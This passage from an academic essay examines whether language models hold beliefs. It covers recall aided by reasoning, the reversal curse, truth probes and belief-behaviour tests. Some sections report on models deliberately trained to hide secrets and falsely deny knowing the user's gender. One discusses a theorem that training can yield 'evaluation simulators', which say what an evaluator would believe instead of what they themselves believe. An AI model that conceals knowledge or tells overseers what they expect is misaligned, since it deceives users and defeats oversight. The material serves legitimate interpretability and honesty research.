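In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated how reasoning could help with such questions. They first replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. With this filler, the model's accuracy was 26.2% on one set of questions and 55.4% on another, compared with 20.6% and 45.7% without reasoning. A single copy of the sentence helped less. Since the filler contains no information, the extra processing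 must have made some facts easier to recall. On the first set, the benefit stopped growing at about 2,000 tokens of filler and then shrank. Filler never did as well as real reasoning.

The content of the reasoning accounted for much of the rest. The researchers extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that linked the answer to the question, and gave the model the remaining facts with reasoning switched off. These facts recovered most of the benefit and worked much better than filler of a similar length. The researchers compare this to priming in people, where thinking of one thing makes related things easier to recall.

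In the researchers' own example, the model may have inferred the answer rather than recalled it. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, it gave a wrong name without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. It also answered correctly when the researchers gave it the list without the answer. It may have stored the order of the kings but not the fact that Birendra was the tenth, and found his number by counting, much as one can work out from the length of April that 31 April doesn't exist. A right answer after reasoning therefore doesn't show that the model had stored that answer, even when the question looks like a simple test of memory.

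Reasoning can also lead a model away from what it has stored. On the second set of questions, the final answer was right 71.1% of the time when all the facts in the reasoning were correct and 32.2% of the time when at least one was false. Some of this gap exists because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

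*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't, by default, reason in the way that best helps them recall what they know, and that further training improves this reasoning. A model's current recall with reasoning switched on is therefore a lower limit on what it has stored.

### Knowing a fact in one direction

The best-known failure of access concerns the order in which a model learned a fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, reported that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they used invented celebrities so that no model could have seen the facts before. For example, a model trained on the statement that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time" was no more likely to produce her name than a random one when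 given the description and asked for the name.

This is the same pattern as with Jack and his neighbour in apartment 23-H, and an access table would record it in two rows. The models had stored "Barrington directed it" but couldn't get from there to "its director is Barrington", a step so short that we would expect anyone who believes the first to believe the second implicitly. For the theory of implicit belief, this means that what follows readily from a belief depends on the believer, and we can't judge it by how easy the inference looks to us.

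*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that reversing a sentence doesn't always produce a statement that the original supports. For example, "Anna is a doctor" doesn't establish who the doctor is, so a model that can't answer "Who is the doctor?" hasn't failed to recall anything.

The effect is now much weaker. In Calderon and colleagues' test, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the article and 74% when it reversed the order. Written reasoning reduced this gap from 9 points to 2. When the models only had to choose the right answer from a list, reversed questions were no harder than the others. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have the association in both directions but have trouble producing the answer in one of them.

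That conclusion may go too far for some models. Certain training methods let a model answer reversed questions, and *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) examined the activations of models trained this way. The activations for a fact and for its reverse were far apart, which suggests that the models had stored two separate entries rather than one fact usable in both directions. GPT-5's training data may have included many of the Wikipedia facts in both orders, so its good results don't show that it can reverse a fact it was trained on in only one order.

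*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traces reversal failures to the order of words in the training text and finds that the models understand inverse relations. A model that has the forward statement in its prompt, or has just written it down while reasoning, should therefore be able to reverse it. This would explain why reasoning helps so much here, and it would mean that the answer is again a new inference from a stored premise.

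### Failures of report

A different difficulty arises when a model can access the information but doesn't give it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built models that do this, so the researchers would know for certain what each one withheld. One learned to give advice suited to a woman, or in another version a man, while denying that it knew the user's gender. Another gave hints about a word that it would never say. A third followed a coded instruction in its prompt without revealing it.

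No training example for the first model stated the user's gender, so the model had to infer it from the advice, much as GPT-3.5 had to infer the location of City 50337. The researchers then gave it new questions with two possible answers, where the right one depended on the user's gender. The original model did about as well as chance. The trained model did far better, about as well as a model that had the information in its prompt. Yet when asked directly, it replied that it had no information about the user's gender. Its advice met the reliance criterion for belief, but its direct answer suggested that it had no such belief.

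The researchers also tried less direct ways to uncover the secrets, and had a smaller model guess each secret from the results. With the best methods, it guessed the user's gender and the coded instruction correctly more than 90% of the time, but it did less well on the secret word. Knowledge that a model doesn't report can thus be quite easy to recover by indirect methods, at least in models briefly trained to keep a secret. The researchers warn that secrets that arise in ordinary training might be more spread out inside the model and harder to find.

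When the question was direct, methods that examine activations helped less than the best other methods. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to answer without first retrieving the secret, so the secret shows up in its activations only some of the time. The denial may then be a habit set off by the form of the question. This makes it harder to describe as a lie, since a liar is usually thinking of the truth while saying something else. In the terms used for the invoice, the model has a dispositional belief about the user that becomes active when it gives advice and may stay inactive when someone asks about it.

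The division between access and report is therefore less sharp than it first seems. If the question never activates the secret, the model has in a sense failed to reach it, even though it could easily do so in another task. The cause differs from the Volvo case, where Gemma answered "BMW" because the wrong answer was much easier to produce, and help with recall might have corrected it. The secret-keeping model had learned to deny the fact, so a hint or more time to reason wouldn't obviously make it more likely to reveal it.

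### Why rewarding true answers doesn't guarantee honest ones

Cywiński and colleagues rewarded their models for denying what they knew. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a theoretical paper from June 2026, argues that models could also fail to report what they know when developers reward only true answers.

In the paper's title, "latent" means hidden from the people asking, not dormant in the model. Suppose developers train a system to report on the weather. The system and the developers both see measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, but nobody measures sunshine, so the developers can't directly check an answer about it. The system may be better than they are at inferring whether the sun was shining, so they would like to be able to ask it.

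The paper represents this as a diagram of causes and effects, in which sunshine influences the measurements, the measurements inform the system's answer, and the answer earns a reward. The system has its own version of the diagram, which stands for its beliefs about how the world works. An answer is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it is the likeliest answer by the system's own beliefs. In symbols, the answer *y* to a question about *Y* is honest if, for every other possible value *y*′,

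P(*Y* = *y* | what the system observes) ≥ P(*Y* = *y*′ | what the system observes)

where P is the system's own probability. If it gives sunshine 0.6, rain 0.2 and fog 0.2, the honest answer is "sunshine". A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will occasionally make a call that is honest and false.

Developers can't observe a system's beliefs, so they can't reward honesty directly. Rewarding truth looks like a good substitute. The paper proves that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable system that observes enough to identify the right answer is truthful exactly when it is honest. The trouble starts with questions that whoever judges the answers can't judge correctly. The main theorem makes three assumptions about the training:

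1. The system earns its reward by giving the answer that the evaluator thinks most likely to be true.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations.
3. The training is indifferent between systems that do equally well, so it may produce any system that does as well as possible on the training questions.

The training may produce an "evaluation simulator", a system that says what the evaluator would believe rather than what it believes itself.

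The paper illustrates the idea of the proof with a system that learns to judge whether computer programs are correct. Suppose an engineer marks its verdicts on 1,000 programs and makes no mistakes. A system that gives its own best guess and one that predicts what the engineer will think would both agree with the engineer every time and earn the full reward, so the results don't favour either. But if a later program has a fault too subtle for the engineer to find, the first system reports the fault. The second also finds it, but says the program is correct because the engineer would think so.

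It would be worse if the engineer made mistakes during training that the system could learn to predict, such as passing any program with tidy comments. The system would then lose some reward by reporting its own best guess. The paper proves that every fully capable system is then an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes are less harmful because no system can predict them, so honest reporting may still earn the most reward.

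The theorem concerns whether a system reports what it believes, and takes for granted that the system can access those beliefs. The paper assumes that systems make the best possible use of what they believe, so none of them would have trouble with the Volvo or the tenth king of Nepal. It also assumes that a system has a best guess about every question someone could ask, which rules out any distinction between retrieving a conclusion and drawing it on the spot. Finally, it assumes that the system and the developers divide the world into the same variables. If an advanced system thought in quite different terms from ours, it would be unclear what would count as an honest answer to some of our questions.

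The theorem depends mostly on its third assumption. If training can produce any system that gets full marks, and an evaluation simulator gets full marks, then training can produce an evaluation simulator. But real training tends to find some solutions more easily than others. This could favour honesty, because a simulator has to model the engineer as well as the program, or it could favour the simulator, because predicting that an engineer will like a program may be easier than finding its faults. The theorem doesn't establish how likely either outcome is, but it shows that good answers during training aren't enough to tell whether a system is honest or a simulator.

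Developers could therefore get around this problem in several ways. They could find a training method that favours honest systems for some other reason, or base the reward partly on what happens inside the system, which the paper suggests as a direction for research. They could also keep to questions that the evaluator can reliably judge, such as whether the date on the invoice is possible. Anyone can check a calendar, so an honest system and an evaluation simulator would both answer that 31 April doesn't exist. But they could give different answers about whether the supplier intended to defraud the customer. If the evaluator tends to trust suppliers with a long record, an evaluation simulator would answer that this one made an innocent mistake, even if its own best guess was fraud.

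## Reading beliefs from a model's activations

An honest system and an evaluation simulator can both give good answers during training, so researchers have tried, mostly with probes, to read what a model takes to be true from its activations instead of its answers. But it is hard to show that what a probe detects is a belief.

### How a truth probe works

Researchers train a truth probe on a model's activations for statements they have labelled true or false. The activations usually come from the end of each statement, where they can reflect the whole statement. Real activations have thousands of numbers per token, but an invented example with two numbers shows the method.

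| Statement | Activations | Label | Score | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April has 30 days | (3, 1) | True | 7 | 0.82 |
| June has 30 days | (3, 3) | True | 9 | 0.97 |
| April has 31 days | (1, 2) | False | 4 | 0.18 |
| June has 31 days | (1, 0) | False | 2 | 0.03 |

The average is (3, 2) for the true statements and (1, 1) for the false ones. The probe uses the difference, (2, 1), as its weights, so a statement's score is twice its first number plus its second. The point halfway between the two averages scores 5.5, and the probe classifies anything above that as true. The formula 1/(1 + exp(5.5 − score)) converts the score into a probability.

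The researchers then test the probe on new statements. If "September has 30 days" produces the activations (2, 3), the statement scores 7, and the probe correctly rates it as likely to be true, with a probability of 0.82.

This test would show only that the probe works for statements about months. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell therefore trained probes on statements about five subjects, such as animals and cities, and tested them on a sixth. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) repeated this with Meta's LLaMA 30b and found accuracies between 69% and 97%.

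They then tested the probes on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." On scientific facts, accuracy fell from just over 80% to about 40%, which is worse than guessing. They trained new probes on the unnegated version of every test sentence and on 550 negated sentences about companies, but accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60%.

The example with months shows how a probe could do worse than guessing. Suppose the activations mainly reflect whether "September" and "30 days" belong together. Then "September doesn't have 30 days" would produce almost the same activations as "September has 30 days", and the probe would classify both as true.

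More varied training data would help with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann think a more basic problem would remain. Researchers can label only statements whose truth is settled, and many other properties coincide with truth in those statements. A probe that detected "true and easy to check online" or "commonly believed" would pass the same tests as one that detected truth, but might fail on the disputed questions that people want a probe for.

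They also doubt that a probe's probabilities are the model's credences. In their analogy, someone forecasts share prices successfully by predicting the opposite of whatever his uncle, who is always wrong, says. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them or use them when he buys shares. Training likewise rewards a probe for accuracy, regardless of what the model does with the information.

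### Replacing labels with consistency

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, or CCS, which needs no labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The researchers give the model both versions of each statement and train a probe to assign them probabilities, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, that make this quantity small:

loss = (1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

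The first term penalises a pair whose probabilities don't sum to 1. A probe that gave every statement 0.5 would satisfy that requirement, so the second term penalises a pair when neither probability is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give a loss of 1.13; 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25; and 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001.

A pair with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.16, so training pushes the probabilities towards 0.99 and 0.01 however unsure the model is. The output therefore can't be the model's credence. Swapping the two ends of the scale barely changes the loss, so the loss also doesn't determine which end means "true". For this reason, researchers count 50% as the method's worst possible accuracy.

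Burns and colleagues often got accuracies above 80%, slightly better than the models' own answers. Accuracy was only 62.1% for GPT-J, the one model in their study built like today's assistants. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30b with simple sentences and their negations, the loss was very low but the accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At two of the three layers, the probe's output averaged at least 0.97 for sentences without "not" and less than 0.04 for sentences with it. The probe had learned to detect negation, although the researchers had adjusted the activations to hide it.

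A more general objection is that truth isn't the only property that satisfies the consistency requirement. For any statement *x* and any property *P*,

Pr(*x* is true and has *P*) + Pr(*x* is false or lacks *P*) = 1

If *P* is "most people believe it", a probe for "true and commonly believed" would be perfectly consistent. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues made a similar argument in 2023 and found that unsupervised methods detect whatever feature is most prominent in the activations, which may not be what the model knows. For emails like the one containing the invoice, that feature might be whether the sender sounds impatient.

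### What later probes added

Later work has dealt with part of the negation problem. Friedman and Duede cite Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who argue that sufficiently large models represent truth along a clear direction in their activations. Bürger and colleagues instead found two directions, one that tracks truth in general and one whose relation to truth depends on whether the sentence is negated.

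Two directions could explain why the early probes got negated sentences backwards. Suppose a true sentence without "not" scores 1 along the general direction and 2 along the other, a false one scores −1 and −2, and negation flips the sign of the second score. A probe trained only on sentences without "not" learns to add the two scores. It gives a true sentence without "not" a total of 1 + 2 = 3, but it gives a true negated sentence 1 − 2 = −1 and classifies it as false. Training on both kinds of sentence would let the probe find the general direction.

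*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) extends CCS to check whether a probe's readings stay consistent when a statement is reversed. It pairs a harmful claim with a safe one, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" with "Women are effective leaders in many fields." Its contradiction score is high when the probe gives both claims high probabilities or both low ones. Probabilities of 0.85 and 0.88 give a score of 0.85 × 0.88 + 0.15 × 0.12 = 0.77, whereas 0.92 and 0.14 give 0.20.

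Across 16 models, larger ones separated the pairs more accurately, and those trained to follow instructions were more stable. As a control, the researchers replaced "not" with a meaningless string. This worsened the results only in models that had separated the pairs well, so their separation depended on more than the presence of an extra word. But the probe might still be distinguishing offensive sentences from inoffensive ones rather than false from true.

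Friedman and Duede object that even a more accurate truth probe might detect what a model accepts rather than what it believes. People sometimes accept a claim for a particular purpose without believing it, as a lawyer may accept a client's story for the length of a trial. A model summarising the email might likewise accept the invoice's date, 31 April, for the sake of the task. Acceptance varies with what is at stake, while belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary the stakes and the evidence separately, which they don't normally do with truth probes.

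### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for an internal representation to count as a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. They designed the requirements for internal representations, but the same requirements can also be used to judge a model's answers.

| Standard | What it requires | A spoken answer | A probe reading |
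|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right where the model should have true beliefs | Easy to check, but a role or a wish to agree can cause errors | Easy to check, but the probe may be detecting something that merely goes with truth |
| Coherence | Negations, combinations and rewordings get matching values | Good in the best recent models, as Potash found | Poor under negation in early probes |
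| Uniformity | One way of reading it works across subjects | The same question can be put about any subject | Researchers have to test it on subjects left out of training |
| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | An answer given after the summary can't have influenced the summary | Researchers can alter the activations and see whether the output changes |

The requirement that a model track truth in the same way across subjects is partly practical. A model could track truth differently for each subject, but researchers would then not know where to look in its activations for a new subject. Better tools could let them use representations that now look too scattered.

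Herrmann and Levinstein give an imagined example of how one might test whether a model uses a representation. A model chooses between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain, and researchers push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then chooses the newspaper, it was using the representation. The test is harder to interpret when the model's goal is unknown, because true beliefs help a deceiver as much as an honest speaker.

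Marks and Tegmark tested whether a model uses a supposed truth representation by altering it while asking the model whether a statement was true. If the answer changes, the model uses the representation to answer questions about truth. It might not use the same representation when summarising an email, so in the invoice example researchers would need to see that altering the representation changes the summary.

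Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four standards with probes on the activations as a whole and on single attention heads, the separate units that compute attention within each layer. They report that large models are strongly sensitive to truth and that pushing activations along the probe's direction reliably changes behaviour. Training on varied data gave a direction that worked across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. Results were particularly good for single heads. They conclude that models can have beliefs under undemanding theories of belief, such as a minimal functionalism that defines belief by the role a state plays.

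This is a clear improvement on the probes of 2023, though it is evidence about models in general rather than about any one summary.

### Why a probe and an answer disagree

A model may give one answer while a probe indicates another. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, describe a model that assigns "yes" a probability of 0.70 when asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, although a probe correctly favours "no". They distinguish three kinds of disagreement, only one of which fits the description of a model that knows the truth and is lying.

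| Kind of disagreement | The model's answer | The probe |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Confident and wrong | Unsure |
| "Deception" | Confident and wrong | Confident and right |
| Heterogeneity | More reliable on some questions | More reliable on others |

They use "deception" only as a label for the pattern and don't claim that the model intends to mislead. They compared probes and answers for GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both now very old, on three sets of questions. On science questions, GPT-J's answers were right 84.1% of the time and the probe was right 88.6% of the time. On a set of true and false claims, the answers were right 50.4% of the time and the probe 71.0%. Only the set of true and false claims had a substantial number of "deception" cases, and the probe was also wrong on many of those claims.

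A suitably weighted average of the probe's probability and the model's raised accuracy on the science questions to 90.5%. The model's answers must therefore have drawn on information that the probe missed. Adding them shouldn't have helped if the probe revealed what the model knew and the answers were a corrupted version of it.

The comparison also gives the probe an advantage, because the probe learned from labelled examples while the model answered without any. After the researchers trained GPT2-XL on similar examples, its answers scored 6.9 and 4.0 points higher than the probe on two sets and 1.7 points lower on the third. Some of the original gap was therefore due to the model's lack of training on the task.

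A much larger gap appears in a study of medical claims. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, asked 22 open models to grade the evidence for a claim as high, moderate, low or very low, and trained probes to predict the same grades. The probes were right 47% of the time in the typical model. The models' stated grades were right 22% of the time, slightly worse than random guessing.

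These accuracies exaggerate the gap. The grade "low" applied to 49% of the test claims, so a model that gave every claim that grade would have beaten the typical probe. The study would have excluded such a model, because it left out models that gave one grade in more than 80% of their usable replies. Also, 96% of the graded claims came from a database that the study divided into bands by an automated quality score. The probes learned the boundaries of these bands from more than 14,000 labelled claims, whereas the models saw at most eight examples.

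The rank correlations avoid the first of these problems. The correlation with the true grades was 0.34 for the probe's scores and about zero for the models' stated grades. The activations evidently carried some information about the grade that was missing from the answers.

The probes mostly picked up vocabulary. A classifier using only the words and letter sequences in each claim had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.72 for the typical probe, and combining the two did not help in any of the 22 models. The probes worked best on the smallest model, which is hard to explain if they were detecting medical judgement. Probes trained on two grading systems did no better than chance on a third system. When Tayebi Arasteh pushed activations along the probe's direction, the models' stated certainty changed no more than it did with a random direction.

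The signal therefore doesn't meet the standards of uniformity and use. A tool that flags claims whose wording suggests weak evidence could still help readers, but the study doesn't show that the models believed the evidence was weak and failed to say so. The study differs in this respect from the work on hidden knowledge about the Volvo B58, where the researchers compared candidate answers to the same question.

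### Systems that put activations into words

A truth probe can test only for what its designers thought of. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) trained a second language model, called a decoder, to answer any question about the first model's activations. Each training example began with an instruction and a request, such as "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" Another model wrote questions and answers about how the first model would behave, and the decoder learned to give those answers from the activations.

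The decoder could have learned just to read the instruction from the activations at the instruction's own words. To prevent this, the researchers sometimes withheld those activations and supplied only the ones for the request. Attention carries information forward from the instruction, so the activations for "What color is the sky?" still reflect the pirate instruction.

In one test, a hidden prompt told the model to pretend to be one of 25 scientists. The decoder received only activations from the user's ordinary requests. Its accuracy in identifying the scientist was 18.7 percentage points higher than that of GPT-4, which read the full conversation. The activations must therefore have contained information that the text didn't make clear.

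Other results are more ambiguous. Given the activations for "LeBron James", the decoder could also answer a question about which sport he plays. But the decoder began as a copy of the model under study, so its weights may contain the same information about basketball. It could have identified the name from the activations and supplied the sport from its own weights.

The invoice presents the same problem. Suppose researchers give a decoder the activations from the summary and ask whether the model considers the date impossible. If the activations carry only "31 April", the decoder can work out for itself that the date is impossible and report this as the model's belief. The question can therefore prompt the decoder to form the belief, much as a direct question can prompt the model to form it.

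A decoder can also invent an answer with no basis in the activations, because its training rewards plausible answers. Researchers can check for this by asking the same question with activations from an unrelated email, or with none at all. To test whether the decoder is doing the reasoning itself, they could teach only the first model an invented calendar in which April has 31 days. If the decoder still reported that the first model considered April 31 impossible, it would be relying on its own knowledge of the calendar.

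Later tools of this kind include the activation oracles and the activation verbaliser that researchers used to look for unspoken awareness of being tested. The oracles can answer open-ended questions, but in Donnelly and colleagues' test the best of them did slightly worse than the best probe. The tools' descriptions are a good source of hypotheses, which researchers can check with a probe or by altering the activations.

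### Representations that a model can report

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for the part of a model's activations that it is ready to put into words. Their tool is the Jacobian lens, which Donnelly and colleagues also tried. For each layer, it estimates how a small change in the activations at one token *t* would affect the final layer at that token and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

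*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final layer, *t*′) / ∂*h*(layer *l*, *t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t*

The researchers multiply a model's activations by *J*ₗ, then convert the result into word scores as the model does after its last layer. This gives a list of the words those activations tend to make the model say, now or later. The averaging separates a general readiness to say "soccer" from whatever would make the model say it in one particular text. "J-space" refers to the patterns that a small number of these words, usually no more than 25, can account for. It contains at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

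In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the lens before the model answered, and when they replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They also split the model's representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping the part inside the J-space put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest at the same strength, even though the part inside made up only 6% or 7% of the variation.

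The J-space also holds content that the model doesn't express. The model was told to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting, and the lens showed "nine" and then "seven". When the model was told to ignore something, that thing appeared in the J-space more often than when it wasn't mentioned, but less often than when the model was told to think about it. Merely mentioning the invoice's date in a question could therefore put the date into the J-space.

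In another test, which bears on what counts as an activated belief, the researchers gave the model a passage that called for an adjective as its next word. When they first asked it to predict the word, it supplied an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the lens. When they first asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three points in the same passage. They think the model used the grammatical category both times, and that the question affected only whether the category's label entered the J-space.

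This suggests that a model can use a proposition without being ready to report it. The invoice's date could have affected the summary in a way the model couldn't have described until someone asked. A direct question would then make information already in use available for the answer, which is more than revealing an existing belief or producing a new one. In this experiment, the question came before the passage and could shape how the model read it. If the question came after the email, the label would have to appear at later tokens.

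Another possible interpretation is that a model supplies an adjective because of many small regularities in how such sentences continue, with no single representation of the property. It would then follow a rule without representing it, like Dennett's pocket calculator.

Stich's distinction between beliefs and subdoxastic states may fit here better than a division into active and inactive states. J-space patterns are to some degree both accessible and freely usable in inference, as he requires beliefs to be. In Anthropic's example, once "France" is in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. The unlabelled adjective is more like a subdoxastic state, because it guides the next word but apparently isn't readily available for the model to report.

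If "impossible" appeared in the J-space while the model was writing its summary, that would be evidence that the problem was salient and that the model could have reported it. It wouldn't show that the model had concluded the date was impossible, because the same word might appear if the model were still considering whether it was, or were representing something else as impossible. The lens as described here gives single words rather than propositions, so it can't distinguish these cases by itself.

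If no such word appeared, the model might still have been using what it knew about April. Anthropic reports that Claude can recall simple facts without the J-space, so it might calculate a payment deadline from the length of the month without the lens detecting it.

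## Whether stated beliefs guide what a model does

Researchers can also compare a model's answers with its decisions, which doesn't require access to its activations. Suppose a model puts the chance that an invoice is fraudulent at 30% and, in a separate conversation, decides to pay it. It may have believed its own figure but given more weight to paying suppliers on time. Holding the payment would also fit 30% if it gave more weight to avoiding losses. It seems researchers would have to know the model's preferences before they could learn anything about its beliefs from its decision.

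### Checking a stated probability against decisions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, get around this by looking at many cases together. Among all the invoices to which the model gives a 30% chance of fraud, it may pay some and hold others, for whatever reasons. But if the 30% reflects all the information the model has about fraud, the invoices it holds should be fraudulent no more often than the ones it pays.

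Write *θ* for the truth (1 if the invoice is fraudulent and 0 if it isn't), *p* for the stated probability and *a* for the action. The condition is that, for every *p* and *a*,

P(*θ* = 1 | *p*, *a*) = P(*θ* = 1 | *p*)

Once we know the probability the model stated, learning what it did gives us no more information about whether the invoice was fraudulent. Statisticians call this conditional independence and write it *a* ⊥ *θ* | *p*. The table gives an invented example with 100 invoices, each of which the model rated at 30%.

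| Decision | Invoices | Fraudulent if the condition holds | Fraudulent in a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the payment | 40 | 12 (30%) | 24 (60%) |
| Pay | 60 | 18 (30%) | 6 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 30 (30%) | 30 (30%) |

The stated probability is perfectly calibrated in both columns, so a calibration test would not detect the difference. In the last column, the model had information that separated the fraudulent invoices from the honest ones, and its decisions reflected that information while its stated probability didn't.

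We can measure the size of the violation by how much knowing the decisions improves a prediction. Predicting 30% for every invoice gives an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Predicting 60% for the held invoices and 10% for the paid ones gives 0.4 × 0.24 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.15, which is 29% lower.

The stated probability doesn't have to be accurate. If half the invoices the model rated at 30% were fraudulent, it would still pass as long as the share was the same among those it held and those it paid. The test assumes that the model's preferences concern only its action and whether the invoice is fraudulent. A model that held every large invoice as a matter of policy could fail without any hidden belief about fraud, if large invoices were fraudulent more often than others with the same stated probability. Yamin and colleagues accept this because the model's behaviour wouldn't show whether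 it was following such a policy or acting on a belief.

They applied the test to GPT-5 (with minimal and with high reasoning), DeepSeek R1, and Llama 4 Scout. The four tasks were diagnosing structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. For 200 cases in each task, they asked each model for a probability and, in a separate conversation, for a decision to diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer. This separation prevented the stated probability from influencing the decision.

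All 16 combinations of model and task violated the condition, mostly by small amounts. Averaged over the tasks, knowing the decision reduced the squared error by 15.2% for Llama, 6.2% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, 5.1% for DeepSeek and 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. The uncertainty ranges for DeepSeek and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning included zero. The reduction averaged 16.3% for heart disease and 2.1% for fever.

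The researchers also checked whether, as the stated probability of a condition rose, a model's decisions shifted towards actions that make more sense if the patient has it. This clearly happened in nine of the 16 combinations. Llama's decisions about fever clearly failed the check, and the other six results were compatible with decisions that never moved the wrong way but sometimes didn't move at all.

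Passing both checks wouldn't prove that the model holds the belief it states, because a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass, as Yamin and colleagues point out. Failing wouldn't prove that the model holds some other belief, because rounding or random variation between replies could also cause a failure. For example, if the model's credences in two cases were 28% and 32% and it rounded both to 30%, its decisions could still reflect the difference, which would violate the condition.

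### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, allow for this kind of noise by treating a model's belief as a hidden number *z*, from 0 to 1, that each answer reflects imperfectly. If the model behaves as though it has a belief, a single value of *z* should account for many different answers about the same case.

The researchers tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For every case, the researchers collected 16 answers: three probability judgements and 13 decisions, such as whether to screen the patient.

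The researchers stated explicit terms for twelve of the decisions, in three ways. They might tell the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 33.3%, say that missing a case was twice as bad as screening a healthy patient, or offer a bet that would win two points or lose one. Anyone who wanted the best average result would start saying yes to all three at the same credence.

For each decision *j*, the researchers assume that

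log[P(yes) / P(no)] = *α*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ × log[*z* / (1 − *z*)]

where *β*ⱼ is positive, so a higher *z* always makes "yes" more likely. If *α* is 2.08 and *β* is 3, for example, the model says yes 11% of the time when *z* is 0.2, half the time when it is one-third, and 96% of the time when it is 0.6. The researchers estimate *α* and *β* from one set of cases. For a new case, they work out which values of *z* would best explain some of the answers, then use these to predict the others.

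For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second hidden number didn't improve the predictions. The strongest models also came close to following the terms in the prompt, but weaker ones often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to make an equivalent choice expressed another way.

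Smolin and Wilder then asked how much of this success they could get from one stated probability. They divided its success above chance by the success of all the other answers together:

share recovered = (ranking score from the stated probability − 0.5) / (ranking score from the other answers − 0.5)

If the stated probability scored 0.87 and the other answers scored 0.90, the share would be 0.37/0.40, or 92.5%. For the best models, the share was over 90%, which means that asking 15 questions instead of one would have added little. It doesn't mean that the stated probability predicted over 90% of decisions correctly. The share was much lower for weaker models, and even the full set of answers predicted their behaviour less well.

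This is good evidence about a model's credences when someone asks. Here the stated probability predicts decisions that the model makes in other conversations, on different terms, which is much of what we would expect a credence to do. That counts against Keeling and Street's doubt that stated probabilities reliably track a model's credences.

The results are much weaker evidence about beliefs that nobody has asked about. All 16 prompts named the matter in question and included an instruction to reason before answering. Asking a model whether to screen someone for kidney disease makes the disease salient, just as a direct question does. A model could have had no view of the patient's kidneys before each prompt and formed the same view all 16 times. Consistent answers therefore show a stable disposition to make that judgment, but not necessarily a belief the model already held.

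Another of Smolin and Wilder's experiments suggests that models form part of this view after the prompt. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per area, then sampled five probabilities after each piece. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. The model's weights and the facts of the case stayed the same, so the written reasoning helped to determine the credence.

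### The reason a model gives and the reason that moved it

A model can report its credence well and still be wrong about why it made a choice. In Freedman and Toni (2026), *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, models chose between two options, such as two drugs, and named the attribute that mattered most. Each drug had a low, medium or high rating for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and every choice involved a trade-off between these attributes.

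To find out what moved the choices, the researchers fitted a formula to each model's decisions on 400 problems:

log[P(A) / P(B)] = *β*₀ + sum over attributes of *β* × (A's rating − B's rating)

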